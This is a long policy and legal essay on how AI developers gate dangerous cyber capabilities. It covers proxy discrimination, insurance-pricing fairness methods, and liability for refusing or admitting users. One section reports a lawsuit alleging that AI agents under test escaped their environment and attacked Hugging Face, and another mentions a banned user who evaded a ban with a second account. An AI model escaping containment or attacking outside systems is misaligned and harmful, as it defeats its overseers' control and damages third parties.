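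A guess of that size about how many attackers a group contains can decide whether the whole group gets access. If each honest user gains $1,000 from a capability and each attacker does $700,000 of damage, a developer breaks even at one attacker in about 700 users. It would admit everyone in a group it believes has one attacker in 1,000 users and refuse everyone in a group it believes has one in 500. A developer that assumes groups differ therefore needs evidence from outside its own monitoring. Without that evidence, it is more defensible to assume equal base rates, because wrongly assuming a difference penalises honest people for belonging to a group.

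### Credit scores and car insurance

A developer that never asks about nationality or race may still use a *proxy*, which is information that stands in for one of them. The best-documented example comes from car insurance. American insurers began using credit histories to predict claims in the mid-1990s. Critics suspected that the scores worked by acting as a proxy for race, and Congress ordered an investigation in 2003.

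*Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), by the US Federal Trade Commission, used policies from 2000 and 2001 at five companies with 27% of the market. The agency added data on race and ethnicity from Social Security records, and data on the income of each customer's neighbourhood.

The scores did predict claims. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid nearly twice as much on customers in the lowest tenth of scores as on those in the highest. After the researchers allowed for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7. But a low score was a poor guide to whether any one customer would make a claim. Customers in the lowest tenth made about 12 collision claims a year per 100 cars, so the great majority made none in a given year.

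Scores also differed sharply by race. The median African American customer ranked at the 23rd percentile and the median Hispanic customer at the 32nd. Adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income raised these medians only to the 27th and 37th percentiles.

To find out how much of the scores' effect came from standing in for race, the researchers built a second set of models that included race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. If low scores predicted claims only because some groups had both lower scores and more claims, the scores should have stopped predicting anything once the model knew the group. They kept most of their power:

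| | In the lowest tenth of scores | Change in predicted claims from using scores | The same change, with the proxy effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 26% | +10% | +8.9% |
| Hispanics | 19% | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Non-Hispanic whites | About 10% | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Asians | About 10% | −4.9% | −4.8% |

About a ninth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth of the increase for Hispanics were therefore due to a proxy effect. The scores also separated safer from riskier drivers within each group, which they couldn't have done if they had only measured race. Some ordinary rating factors were proxies to a similar degree. For example, a measure of risk by location raised predicted claims for African Americans by 5.4%, or 4.7% with the proxy effect removed.

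The FTC then tried to build a fairer score from 180 credit-history variables. It controlled for race when choosing the variables, built a model using only white customers' data, and gave less weight to the variables that differed most between groups. None of these attempts narrowed the gap between groups while keeping the score's predictive power.

Consumer groups rejected the study. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) objected that the FTC had found no explanation for the link between credit and claims, and that without one insurers could just as well price by hair colour. Birny Birnbaum, a former insurance regulator, called the report "simply advocacy for insurers". The five companies had originally supplied their data for a study commissioned by insurance trade associations, which is a reason for some caution. The FTC checked the claims against a separate industry database and found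 a broadly similar pattern, but it agreed that it couldn't explain the link.

The racial effect of using credit is much larger than the small proxy effect. Removing the proxy effect entirely would still leave African Americans with predicted claims 8.9% higher than if insurers ignored credit. No test for proxies can settle whether they should pay for that difference. The US Supreme Court faced the same question about shared risk in Manhart, a case over women's pensions.

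### Why leaving out the factor doesn't work

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, call a rule a proxy only when it is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it affects a protected group differently. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Many members have a family history of those cancers, so membership is a proxy for genetic risk. African Americans also pay more as a result, but membership is not a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well if the model already knew each customer's race.

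By this test, requiring a penetration-testing certificate is probably not a proxy for nationality, even if it excludes most testers in some countries. The certificate is useful because it shows skill and ties a person to a profession. It would become a proxy if, in the developer's data, certificates predicted honesty only because people from certain countries rarely held them.

Withholding a forbidden trait from a learning system doesn't prevent the system from using it indirectly, according to Prince and Schwarcz. The system uses whatever improves its predictions. If the trait predicts the outcome and no permitted data captures the same information more directly, the system will reconstruct the trait from whatever is correlated with it. Removing obvious stand-ins, such as postcodes, leads it to use less obvious ones. They call this result "virtually inevitable", and it can happen without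 anyone at the company intending or noticing it.

The FTC's modest figures don't refute them, because the agency studied a simple score built from one kind of record. A monitor of AI accounts could draw on the language of a prompt and the user's working hours, payment method and email provider. Together these may identify a user's country quite reliably, even if the developer removes country from the data. The danger is greatest when there are few confirmed attackers. If four of the ten known attackers write in the same language, a model may learn to rate everyone who writes in it as high-risk.

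The remedies Prince and Schwarcz suggest include listing the permitted factors and forbidding all others, and requiring that each factor have a plausible causal link to the outcome. Anthropic's published requirements for its cyber tiers come close to such a list for applications. The inputs to account monitoring are harder to restrict in advance, because investigators don't know which signs the next attacker will leave. Prince and Schwarcz would also consider making companies collect and disclose data on how their decisions affect protected groups.

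### Averaging over the forbidden trait

Another remedy changes the calculation instead of the list of factors. The actuary Mathias Lindholm and three co-authors published it in 2022, and the same team restates it in a later paper that year, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*. The insurer first predicts losses as accurately as it can, using the forbidden trait d along with the permitted information x. It then averages the predictions over the trait, with the same weights for every customer:

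price(x) = sum over all groups d of P(d) × expected loss(x, d),

where P(d) is usually the share of all customers in group d. An insurer that just deletes the trait also ends up with an average, but weighted by P(d | x), the share of group d among customers who have the information x. Those weights let x reveal the trait.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, half in group A and half in group B. Of the 500 who live in the north, 80% belong to A, and of the 500 in the south, 80% belong to B:

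| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, group A | $400 | $600 |
| Expected loss, group B | $600 | $800 |
| Price if the insurer deletes the group | $440 | $760 |
| Discrimination-free price | $500 | $700 |

Moving south adds $200 to anyone's expected loss. An insurer that deletes group membership from its data charges southerners $320 more than northerners, because a southerner is probably in group B. The extra $120 is the proxy effect, and the discrimination-free price removes it. The insurer collects $600,000 under either set of prices here. In other cases the totals can differ, and the insurer may need different weights to cover its losses.

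Members of B still pay more under the new prices, $660 on average compared with $540 for A, because more of them live in the south. Lindholm and colleagues say that their definition covers only the inference of the trait, not wider questions of fairness. Later methods examine causes more closely. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) mentions one that separates the causal paths by which a trait can affect the price, which would help a society that objects to only some of those paths.

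An AI developer could use the same formula with the probability of misuse in place of the expected loss. It would need to know which group each user in its training data belonged to, and how often people in each group later misused the model. Lindholm and colleagues reduce the first requirement with a neural network that needs to know the group of only some customers. On synthetic data, the network remained accurate when much of that information was missing. No comparable method helps with the second requirement, because a handful of confirmed attackers is too few to estimate a rate of misuse for each group. A developer could instead predict which messages experts would label dangerous, for which data are plentiful, but any bias in the labels would remain.

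The formula also conflicts with privacy, because proving that a score doesn't depend on race or nationality requires a record of people's race or nationality. Developers already hold some of this information, since a passport shows its owner's nationality and sex. But Anthropic promises to use verification data only to confirm identity, and checking its scores for bias with that data would require an exception. An outside auditor could compare the scores and return only totals for each group, so the developer would never add these traits to a user's file.

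### Factors the law requires

Developers can reply that governments require some group distinctions. Sanctions forbid companies from serving listed people and, in some cases, whole territories, and a developer can't waive those rules for an applicant who seems honest.

A legal ban answers the complaint that the developer chose to discriminate, but it covers fewer people than it may seem to. A sanctions list names particular people and organisations. It gives no reason to suspect everyone with the same passport, still less someone who left that country years ago. A ban also doesn't predict what an individual will do, so a developer should apply it as a separate rule. Including it in the risk score could train the model to give high risk scores to anyone who resembles the people it excludes. Name checks need particular care because honest people can fail them just by sharing a common name with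 someone on a list. Comparing dates of birth would clear most of them.

Many exclusions have other causes. OpenAI attributes some refusals to its "current identity-verification and eligibility requirements" and may add regions later, but it doesn't give a reason for each region it leaves out. Some regions may be under sanctions, while in others the company may have no reliable way to check documents. If it published the reason for each region, people in regions where documents are hard to check would know that better verification could eventually give them access.

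## Legal exposure for refusing users and for admitting them

A company can break sanctions law by serving a sanctioned person, even by honest mistake, but under most American discrimination law it is liable for refusing someone only if it meant to discriminate. A cautious American developer may therefore worry more about one sanctioned customer than about many honest applicants it wrongly turns away. People in the European Union have stronger rights when a company refuses them, including a right to an explanation. Legislators wrote almost none of these rules with gated capabilities in mind, so much of what follows depends on how courts extend older cases.

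### Refusal and American discrimination law

A business in the United States can generally refuse a customer for any reason that no statute forbids. Lacking a certificate or an employer is not a protected trait, so an applicant refused for that reason has to connect the refusal to a trait that is protected.

Section 1981, a federal law originally from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone within US jurisdiction the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". It binds private companies, and a user who joins an access tier accepts a contract, so the law plausibly covers refusals. The Supreme Court held in *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987) that it also covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics. But the applicant must prove that the discrimination was intentional and, since *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned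 Media* (2020), that they would have got the contract if not for their race. A selfie check therefore doesn't break this law merely because it fails more often for dark-skinned people.

It is unclear what counts as intent when a model learns to discriminate by itself. An engineer who tells a model to score surnames has chosen to do so, but nobody makes that choice if the model reconstructs ancestry from email providers and working hours, as Prince and Schwarcz expect. The developer's legal position gets worse if it keeps using the score after an audit reveals the pattern, though even then courts don't usually treat knowing about an effect as intending it.

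Courts disagree about whether Section 1981 also stops private companies from discriminating against non-citizens. The federal appeals court in New York ruled in *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998) that it does, while the one in New Orleans ruled in 1987, before Congress amended the statute, that it does not. In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, read the statute as forbidding discrimination by citizenship and let a US citizen sue over an alleged preference for hiring visa holders. A foreign student in San Francisco whom OpenAI or Anthropic refused only for not being a citizen would therefore have a serious claim, unless federal law required the refusal. A tester applying from Nairobi would not have this claim because they would be outside US jurisdiction.

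California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses of every kind from discriminating by race, ancestry, national origin, disability, citizenship, immigration status or primary language, among other traits. A successful plaintiff gets at least $4,000 per violation. A companion section forbids businesses from blacklisting or refusing to deal with any person in the state on the same grounds, and "person" includes companies. A small security firm could use that section if a developer refused to deal with it because of its owner's national origin.

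California's courts already apply the Act to online services. In *White v. Square* (2019), a bankruptcy lawyer sued a payments company whose terms excluded his profession. The California Supreme Court held that people can sue if they visit a website intending to sign up and leave after reading terms that exclude them. It didn't decide whether the Act bars discrimination based on occupation. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), an appeals court allowed a woman to pursue her claim that Facebook's advertising tools had kept life insurance adverts from her because of her age and sex.

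The Unruh Act mostly requires intent too. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991), the court let a landlord demand a minimum income, even though the rule excluded more women than men. A certificate requirement that excludes most testers from some countries would probably survive for the same reason. Scoring by language is riskier, because a developer that knowingly rated everyone who writes in a certain language as high-risk would be using a trait the Act lists.

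Policies that look neutral but burden one group more have a *disparate impact*. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement as little priority as the law allows, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal money. These changes help developers little, because Section 1981 never covered disparate impact and the Unruh Act covers it only for some disability claims. They matter more to a university that vouches for its researchers, since most universities take federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute or bind the states. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rules in December 2025. Those rules extend to public accommodations and contracts, but nobody has tested whether they cover access tiers.

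The law expressly permits much of the sorting that insurers do. State insurance codes typically forbid only "unfair" discrimination, such as charging different prices to people with the same expected loss, so insurers can charge for real differences in risk. The Americans with Disabilities Act also exempts underwriting that follows state law. The employer in Manhart had no such permission under employment law, and developers have none for access decisions. A developer that refused people by race could not defend itself under Section 1981 by proving that race predicted misuse.

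### Evidence bought from a vendor

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates *consumer reports*. A consumer report is information about a person's credit, character, reputation or way of living that a *consumer reporting agency* supplies to help another organisation decide whether that person qualifies for something. The main uses are credit, insurance and jobs, but the Act also covers a business's legitimate need for information in a transaction the consumer started. An agency is any organisation that regularly assembles or evaluates such information for others, whether for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative.

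A company's first-hand information about its dealings with a customer is generally not a consumer report. OpenAI can therefore restrict an account because of that account's own requests without triggering the Act. The answer changes with the source of the evidence:

| Evidence behind a refusal | Likely to be a consumer report? |
|---|---|
| The developer's own logs of the account | No |
| Certificates and contracts that the applicant supplied | No |
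| A vendor's finding that a passport is genuine and matches a selfie | Probably not, if it only confirms identity |
| A vendor's risk score built from other companies' records | Quite possibly |
| A pooled database of people whom other developers refused | Probably |

If a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the developer must tell the applicant and name the agency that supplied it. The notice must also include the applicant's right to dispute errors and to request a free copy of the report within 60 days. The agency usually has 30 days to investigate a dispute. These rules would be a large change from a system in which support staff can't explain a failed check.

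Check verification is the closest precedent. American shops used to ask companies such as Certegy and TeleCheck whether to accept a customer's check. The FTC treated both as consumer reporting agencies under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and each agreed to pay $3.5 million, Certegy in 2013 and TeleCheck in 2014, over alleged failures that included how they handled disputes. A vendor that advises developers whether to accept a user provides a similar service, but the Act may not apply to it. The vendor may say that it only prevents fraud and doesn't judge eligibility, and courts may be less willing to apply a consumer statute to someone who wants access for work. The Act doesn't cover reports on organisations, which excludes most applicants for the higher cyber tiers.

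Name checks have already led to an expensive case. The credit bureau TransUnion sold lenders an alert for customers whose names matched one on the US sanctions list, but it compared only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after getting an alert, and his wife had to buy the car instead. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose misleading reports had gone to a business could claim damages for the careless matching. A developer that ran the same check on its own applicants might not be covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), because it would not be supplying a report to anyone.

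### Face checks

The FTC can also act against any business practice that is unfair, meaning that it causes substantial injury which consumers can't reasonably avoid and which the practice's benefits don't outweigh. It used this power in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose staff followed and accused shoppers after false facial recognition matches. In one incident, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

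Besides the five-year ban, the order set conditions for any later biometric security system. Rite Aid would have to test its accuracy, tell people when it added them to a database or acted against them over a match, and answer their complaints in writing. The order binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in 2025, but it shows other companies what the FTC has considered reasonable. A developer that compares selfies with a list of banned users does something similar. Its applicants face an error message and lost work rather than a public search, and nobody has tested whether the FTC could prove that this injury is substantial.

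Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act applies even when the face check works. A company must publish a retention policy, give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. Anyone whose rights it violates can claim $1,000 if the violation was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. A 2024 amendment limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method, but a faulty consent form shown to 10,000 applicants in Illinois could still cost the company $10 million.

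Hiring a vendor may not remove this risk. Anthropic describes itself as the controller of its users' verification data, meaning it decides how Persona uses the data and how long Persona keeps it. Although Persona holds the images, a plaintiff would probably sue both companies and argue that Anthropic obtained the scans through its contractor. Courts would have to decide whether setting the rules and being able to view the records counts as obtaining the scans. Insurers have an advantage here too, because the Illinois law exempts financial institutions subject to federal financial privacy rules, which cover insurance companies.

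### Automated refusals in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. If the decision uses biometric data, the company usually needs explicit consent.

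Human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has real influence over it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Article 22 applied to some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers because staff had played little more than a symbolic part in them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a more substantial review, in which trained staff look at a flagged conversation in context, along with patterns over time, before deciding whether to ban the account. OpenAI's temporary safety checks and its more cautious boundary for higher-risk accounts may involve no such review.

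It is harder to predict whether those measures affect people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. Refusing someone a loan does, but refusing help with an exploit matters a great deal to someone whose job depends on that help and hardly at all to a hobbyist. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to X, formerly Twitter, which had automatically made a user's account harder to find without telling him. He used the account for his work, and the court considered the effect significant. A developer that quietly gives a professional a more restricted model is in a similar position, though other courts don't have to follow a Dutch district court.

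If Article 22 does apply, OpenAI's rule that support staff can't override a failed identity check looks hard to defend, because the applicant would be entitled to reach someone who could change the result. This would mostly help individual applicants, since the GDPR protects people and not companies.

In 2023 the European Court of Justice extended Article 22 of the GDPR to companies that sell scores. A bank had refused a loan after receiving the applicant's score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A company that sells user risk scores to AI developers would therefore owe duties directly to the people it scores if developers normally follow its scores.

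In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much she can see.

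A developer can easily explain a refusal based on published criteria, for example by telling the applicant that a second certified tester would have been enough. Explaining a refusal based on monitoring is much harder, because an attacker who learns which message raised an alarm can rewrite it. The ruling allows a court to protect some details, but it doesn't support automatically refusing all explanation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. That would make it easier for developers to automate decisions, and applicants would keep the right to contest them.

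European law treats indirect discrimination more strictly than American law. A 2000 directive covers goods and services available to the public and forbids neutral practices that put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the company can justify them. An applicant who kept failing a face check because of dark skin wouldn't have to prove intent. The developer would have to show that its check was appropriate and necessary, which may be difficult if a more accurate product was on sale. The directive doesn't cover differences in treatment based on nationality.

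The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. A developer that judges an account by its use of the same model is mostly safe on the first condition, but not if it lowers a biologist's score because of political posts or missed loan payments. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an insurer that uses unrelated bank data to set life insurance premiums. Permanently banning a user for one ambiguous question might be disproportionate.

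The other ban covers AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Refusing an applicant because a model predicts hacking from their age, country and profession comes close to this. Restricting an account that has tried to build ransomware does not, because the decision is based on what the user did. The guidelines generally exclude a private company that profiles customers to protect its own business, unless it acts for the police or under certain legal duties. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the exclusion may not cover a developer that says it refuses people to prevent crimes against the public, since that goes beyond protecting its own business. Both bans apply only to AI systems, so they don't cover a simple rule written by a person, such as requiring a registration to be at least a year old.

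### Negligence and the duty to protect strangers

A hospital attacked by an approved user has no contract with the developer, so it would probably sue for negligence. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused its loss. Duty is the first obstacle, because American law doesn't generally require a company to stop somebody else's crime unless it has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim.

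A therapist's relationship with a patient can create a legal duty to protect other people. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable victim from a patient they know, or should know, to be dangerous. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that now impose such a duty and 17 that permit a warning.

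Lior, a law professor, argues for applying a narrow version of the Tarasoff duty to AI companies, starting with conversations that their software has already flagged. Confidentiality is weaker for a chatbot than for a therapist, which makes a duty to disclose easier to justify. But even trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, and companies monitoring millions of users would raise many false alarms. Often there is also no identifiable victim, unlike in Tarasoff. This is a bigger problem for gated capabilities, since someone building malware or a pathogen may not have chosen a target.

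Several pending cases test this duty. OpenAI suspended a user in British Columbia in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it saw no immediate risk of severe harm. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that she had bypassed the ban by opening a second account, and that OpenAI wants Canadian courts to hear the negligence claims. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

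OpenAI's best argument is that it had no duty to report dangerous users. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, agrees that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to do so, and criticises the gap. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

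These plaintiffs complain largely about what OpenAI failed to do, whereas the hospital could complain that the developer reviewed an attacker's application and then unlocked a capability it kept from everyone else. Courts are more willing to find a duty when the defendant's own conduct created the risk, a distinction the California Supreme Court drew in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). That distinction could matter more for gated capabilities than the comparison with therapists.

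Vetting also weakens the defence that a developer treated all its users alike. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack, partly because the companies had treated the terrorists like any other users. A developer that has read someone's file and given them special access can't make that argument. But liability for aiding an attack requires knowing help, and an honest mistake in vetting falls far short of that.

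### Negligent entrustment

Someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend can be liable if the friend crashes. The legal term is *negligent entrustment*, which means supplying something to a person the supplier knows or has reason to know is likely to use it dangerously. This rule fits decisions about AI access better than most legal rules do, because it directly addresses giving the wrong person the means to do harm.

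A woman in San Francisco sued OpenAI in April 2026. According to her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), an automated system flagged her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. A human reviewer then decided the flag was a mistake and restored his access. In November she told OpenAI that he was using ChatGPT to stalk her. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, took no action. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced charges including bomb threats and assault. These are allegations, and her lawyers have not seen his full chat logs.

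Courts developed entrustment law around physical objects such as cars and guns, so OpenAI could dispute whether it covers a hosted service. The complaint addresses this by alleging that OpenAI controlled the account and could suspend it at any time. That control makes a developer look more responsible than a car dealer, who can't take back a car after seeing how the buyer drives. The claim still requires that the developer knew or had reason to know of the risk, which may not be true if a patient criminal passed every check with genuine documents. A stolen account is a different case, because the developer never chose to entrust the thief with anything.

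The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The man was not a party to the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) asks whether it matters that he had no chance to assert his free speech rights, and whether a court could cut someone off from Gmail in the same way. A victim's claim for wrongful admission can thus lead to a refusal that the user can't contest.

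### A duty that comes from offering to check

A company with no duty to protect strangers can acquire one by starting to protect them. Under the traditional rule, someone who undertakes a service they should recognise as necessary to protect others must perform it with reasonable care. They are liable for carelessness if it increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty someone else owed the victim, or if the harm happened because someone relied on them.

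Insurers have been sued on this theory because they inspect the workplaces they insure. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an insurer that had carelessly inspected a construction site where a hoist later fell. Illinois and many other states then gave insurers some statutory protection, partly so they would keep inspecting. Developers have no equivalent protection for vetting users.

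OpenAI's April 2026 safety statement would interest a plaintiff's lawyer because in it the company undertakes to review flagged accounts, ban a violent user's other accounts, take steps to stop new ones, and notify the police of imminent and credible threats. OpenAI published it after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so it matters mainly for later cases.

A developer's general promise to vet its users isn't enough by itself to make it liable. A hospital attacked by one of those users probably didn't relax its own defences because of the vetting, so reliance would be hard to prove. A careless check increased the risk if the developer would otherwise have kept the capability switched off, but not if everyone would otherwise have had it. Reliance is easier to prove when one institution vouches for a user to another. If a model's host skips its own review because a university endorsed the applicant,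 the host has relied on the university, which could then share the liability.

### When a flag becomes evidence

Once a developer owes a duty, the victim has to show that the harm was foreseeable. One obvious piece of evidence is a record that the developer's own software had marked the attacker as dangerous. Jane Doe's complaint cites the weapons flag as proof that OpenAI knew. Lior describes a similar case, *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son killed himself. The father alleges that Google never restricted the account.

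A flag would very probably be relevant evidence, but it doesn't prove that a reasonable company would have refused the user. In the earlier example of a million users, only about one in 1,100 flagged users was malicious. A jury would see only the one who attacked a hospital, so the developer would need to introduce evidence of the score's precision to show how little the flag meant.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If an attacker would do $1 million of damage, each flagged account carries about $900 of expected harm. A ten-minute review costs perhaps $10, so it is worthwhile even if reviewers recognise only one attacker in 50. A ban is not worthwhile, because it costs a harmless user $1,000 of benefit. On these figures,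 a developer would be careless to ignore the flag, but not to leave the account open after reviewing it. If the attacker would do $10 million of damage, leaving the account open would be careless too.

The developer's own rules can hurt it more in court than the score. If its policy sends every account above a threshold to a reviewer and nobody reviewed the attacker's account, the victim can point to a skipped precaution that the company itself considered necessary. A documented review that cleared the user would help the defence, as would a low score, but only if the developer had reason to trust it. If the developer tightens its rules after an attack, federal evidence law generally bars plaintiffs from using the change to prove negligence.

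Lior warns that a broad duty could encourage companies to stop monitoring users to avoid knowing about misuse, but expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance. This strategy would be especially weak for gated capabilities. Liability often depends on what a defendant should have known, and a developer that sells access to exploit-writing tools without monitoring their use would struggle to defend that as reasonable.

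The victim must also prove causation and a recoverable loss. If the attacker could have done the same damage with an open-weight model, the developer can argue that its approval made no difference, and this argument gets stronger as open models catch up. Some losses may not be recoverable. In a 2019 case about a gas leak, the California Supreme Court barred nearby businesses from recovering lost income when they had suffered no injury or property damage. A hospital that lost only revenue in a ransomware attack could face the same obstacle, while a patient injured because the records were locked would not.

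A motor insurer that accepts a reckless driver by mistake knows its maximum loss, because the policy has a limit. If courts find that AI developers owe a duty to victims, a developer that approves an attacker by mistake will have no policy limit to cap the damages it owes.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's November 2026 lawsuit concerns AI agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, not a customer OpenAI had vetted. Its arguments about foreseeability could still be used against a developer that approves a user who then causes harm.

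The California Attorney General's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out the safeguards it uses in its public models, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also relies on OpenAI's nearly ten years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks.

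A plaintiff could make the same kind of argument about access. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models' cyber abilities are and lifts some safeguards on the most capable models for approved users. Its safety documents list mistaken approvals and the return of banned users among the remaining risks. After an attack, a lawyer could quote those documents as proof that the company expected something like it. This gives developers a reason to publish less, which would be bad because these documents are among the best evidence outsiders have. A court could reduce the problem by treating a published risk as a reason to ask what the company did about it rather than as an admission of fault.

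The state's claims are also easier to bring than a victim's negligence suit. California alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which requires it to show that OpenAI owed a duty to a particular victim. It seeks an injunction, restitution and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. A developer that advertised careful vetting and then approved people without checking their documents could face that claim even if no approved user attacked anyone. OpenAI has replied that California is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it published a technical report and strengthened its safeguards.

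### Sanctions and export controls

US sanctions cover listed people, companies that listed people own by half or more, and a few whole territories. Civil liability is strict, so a developer can break the rules without knowing who its customer was. The maximum penalty per violation is more than $370,000, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. The Treasury reduces penalties for companies that had a good compliance programme and reported their own violations. Amazon paid only about $135,000 in 2020 to settle hundreds of apparent violations. Its software had missed, among other things, a Crimean address written as "Yalta, Krimea".

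Sanctions rules plausibly apply to every paid account, not just the gated tiers, though some exemptions cover information and ordinary internet communication. Whether those exemptions extend to an AI model's answers is largely untested. A developer has a strong defence to a discrimination claim if it refuses everyone in a sanctioned territory, but refusing everyone with that country's passport, wherever they live, may go further than sanctions require.

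Export controls depend on both what the developer supplies and who receives it. American rules restrict certain software and technology for breaking into computers and for working with dangerous pathogens. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Developers may therefore have a lawful reason to ask about nationality, but the rules exempt information that is already public, which covers much of the information a model can provide.

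Regulators have generally treated using software over the internet as different from exporting it, and Congress has considered bills to extend export controls to remote access. It is harder to say whether a model's answer can itself be a controlled export. The most likely candidate is a new exploit or laboratory protocol written for one user and never published. The government's January 2025 rule on AI exports wouldn't have settled this, because it dealt with chips and model weights. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

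Companies can also use compliance as an excuse to ask for too much information. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had used export rules to demand unnecessary documents from non-citizen recruits. That case rested on employment law, but the Unruh Act could support a similar complaint from customers in California.

### Shared lists of refused users

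If developers shared lists of excluded users, as Feldman and colleagues propose for biological models, each developer's refusals and mistakes would have more serious consequences.

Antitrust law is the most obvious concern, because competitors may not agree to boycott a customer and a few companies supply most of the strongest models. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed rivals to exchange information about customers who were obtaining cement by fraud. The developers' safest course is to share facts about misuse and let each company decide for itself whom to refuse. A rule that every company must refuse anyone on a shared list would be much riskier, especially if the companies also used the list against people who resold access or complained about prices.

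The European Court of Justice took a similar view of credit registers in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006). It found that a register doesn't normally restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, the register doesn't reveal which lender supplied the information, and all lenders can join on equal terms. The market for frontier AI models may be too concentrated to meet the first condition.

Insurers are partly exempt from federal antitrust law where states regulate their business, although Congress removed most of the exemption for health insurance in 2021. AI developers have no general equivalent. A 2015 law protects companies that exchange technical signs of cyberattacks, but it lapsed in October 2025 and Congress has since revived it for limited periods. It also requires companies to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, so it is a poor basis for sharing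 a list of users' names.

Falsely calling someone an attacker can also be defamatory. American law usually gives some protection to companies that share information in a common interest, but they can lose it by acting with malice or telling people who have no need to know. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages against a credit agency that had wrongly told only five subscribers that a building firm was bankrupt. An entry recording that a developer closed an account on a certain date for repeated requests to write ransomware is easier to defend than one that calls the user a criminal.

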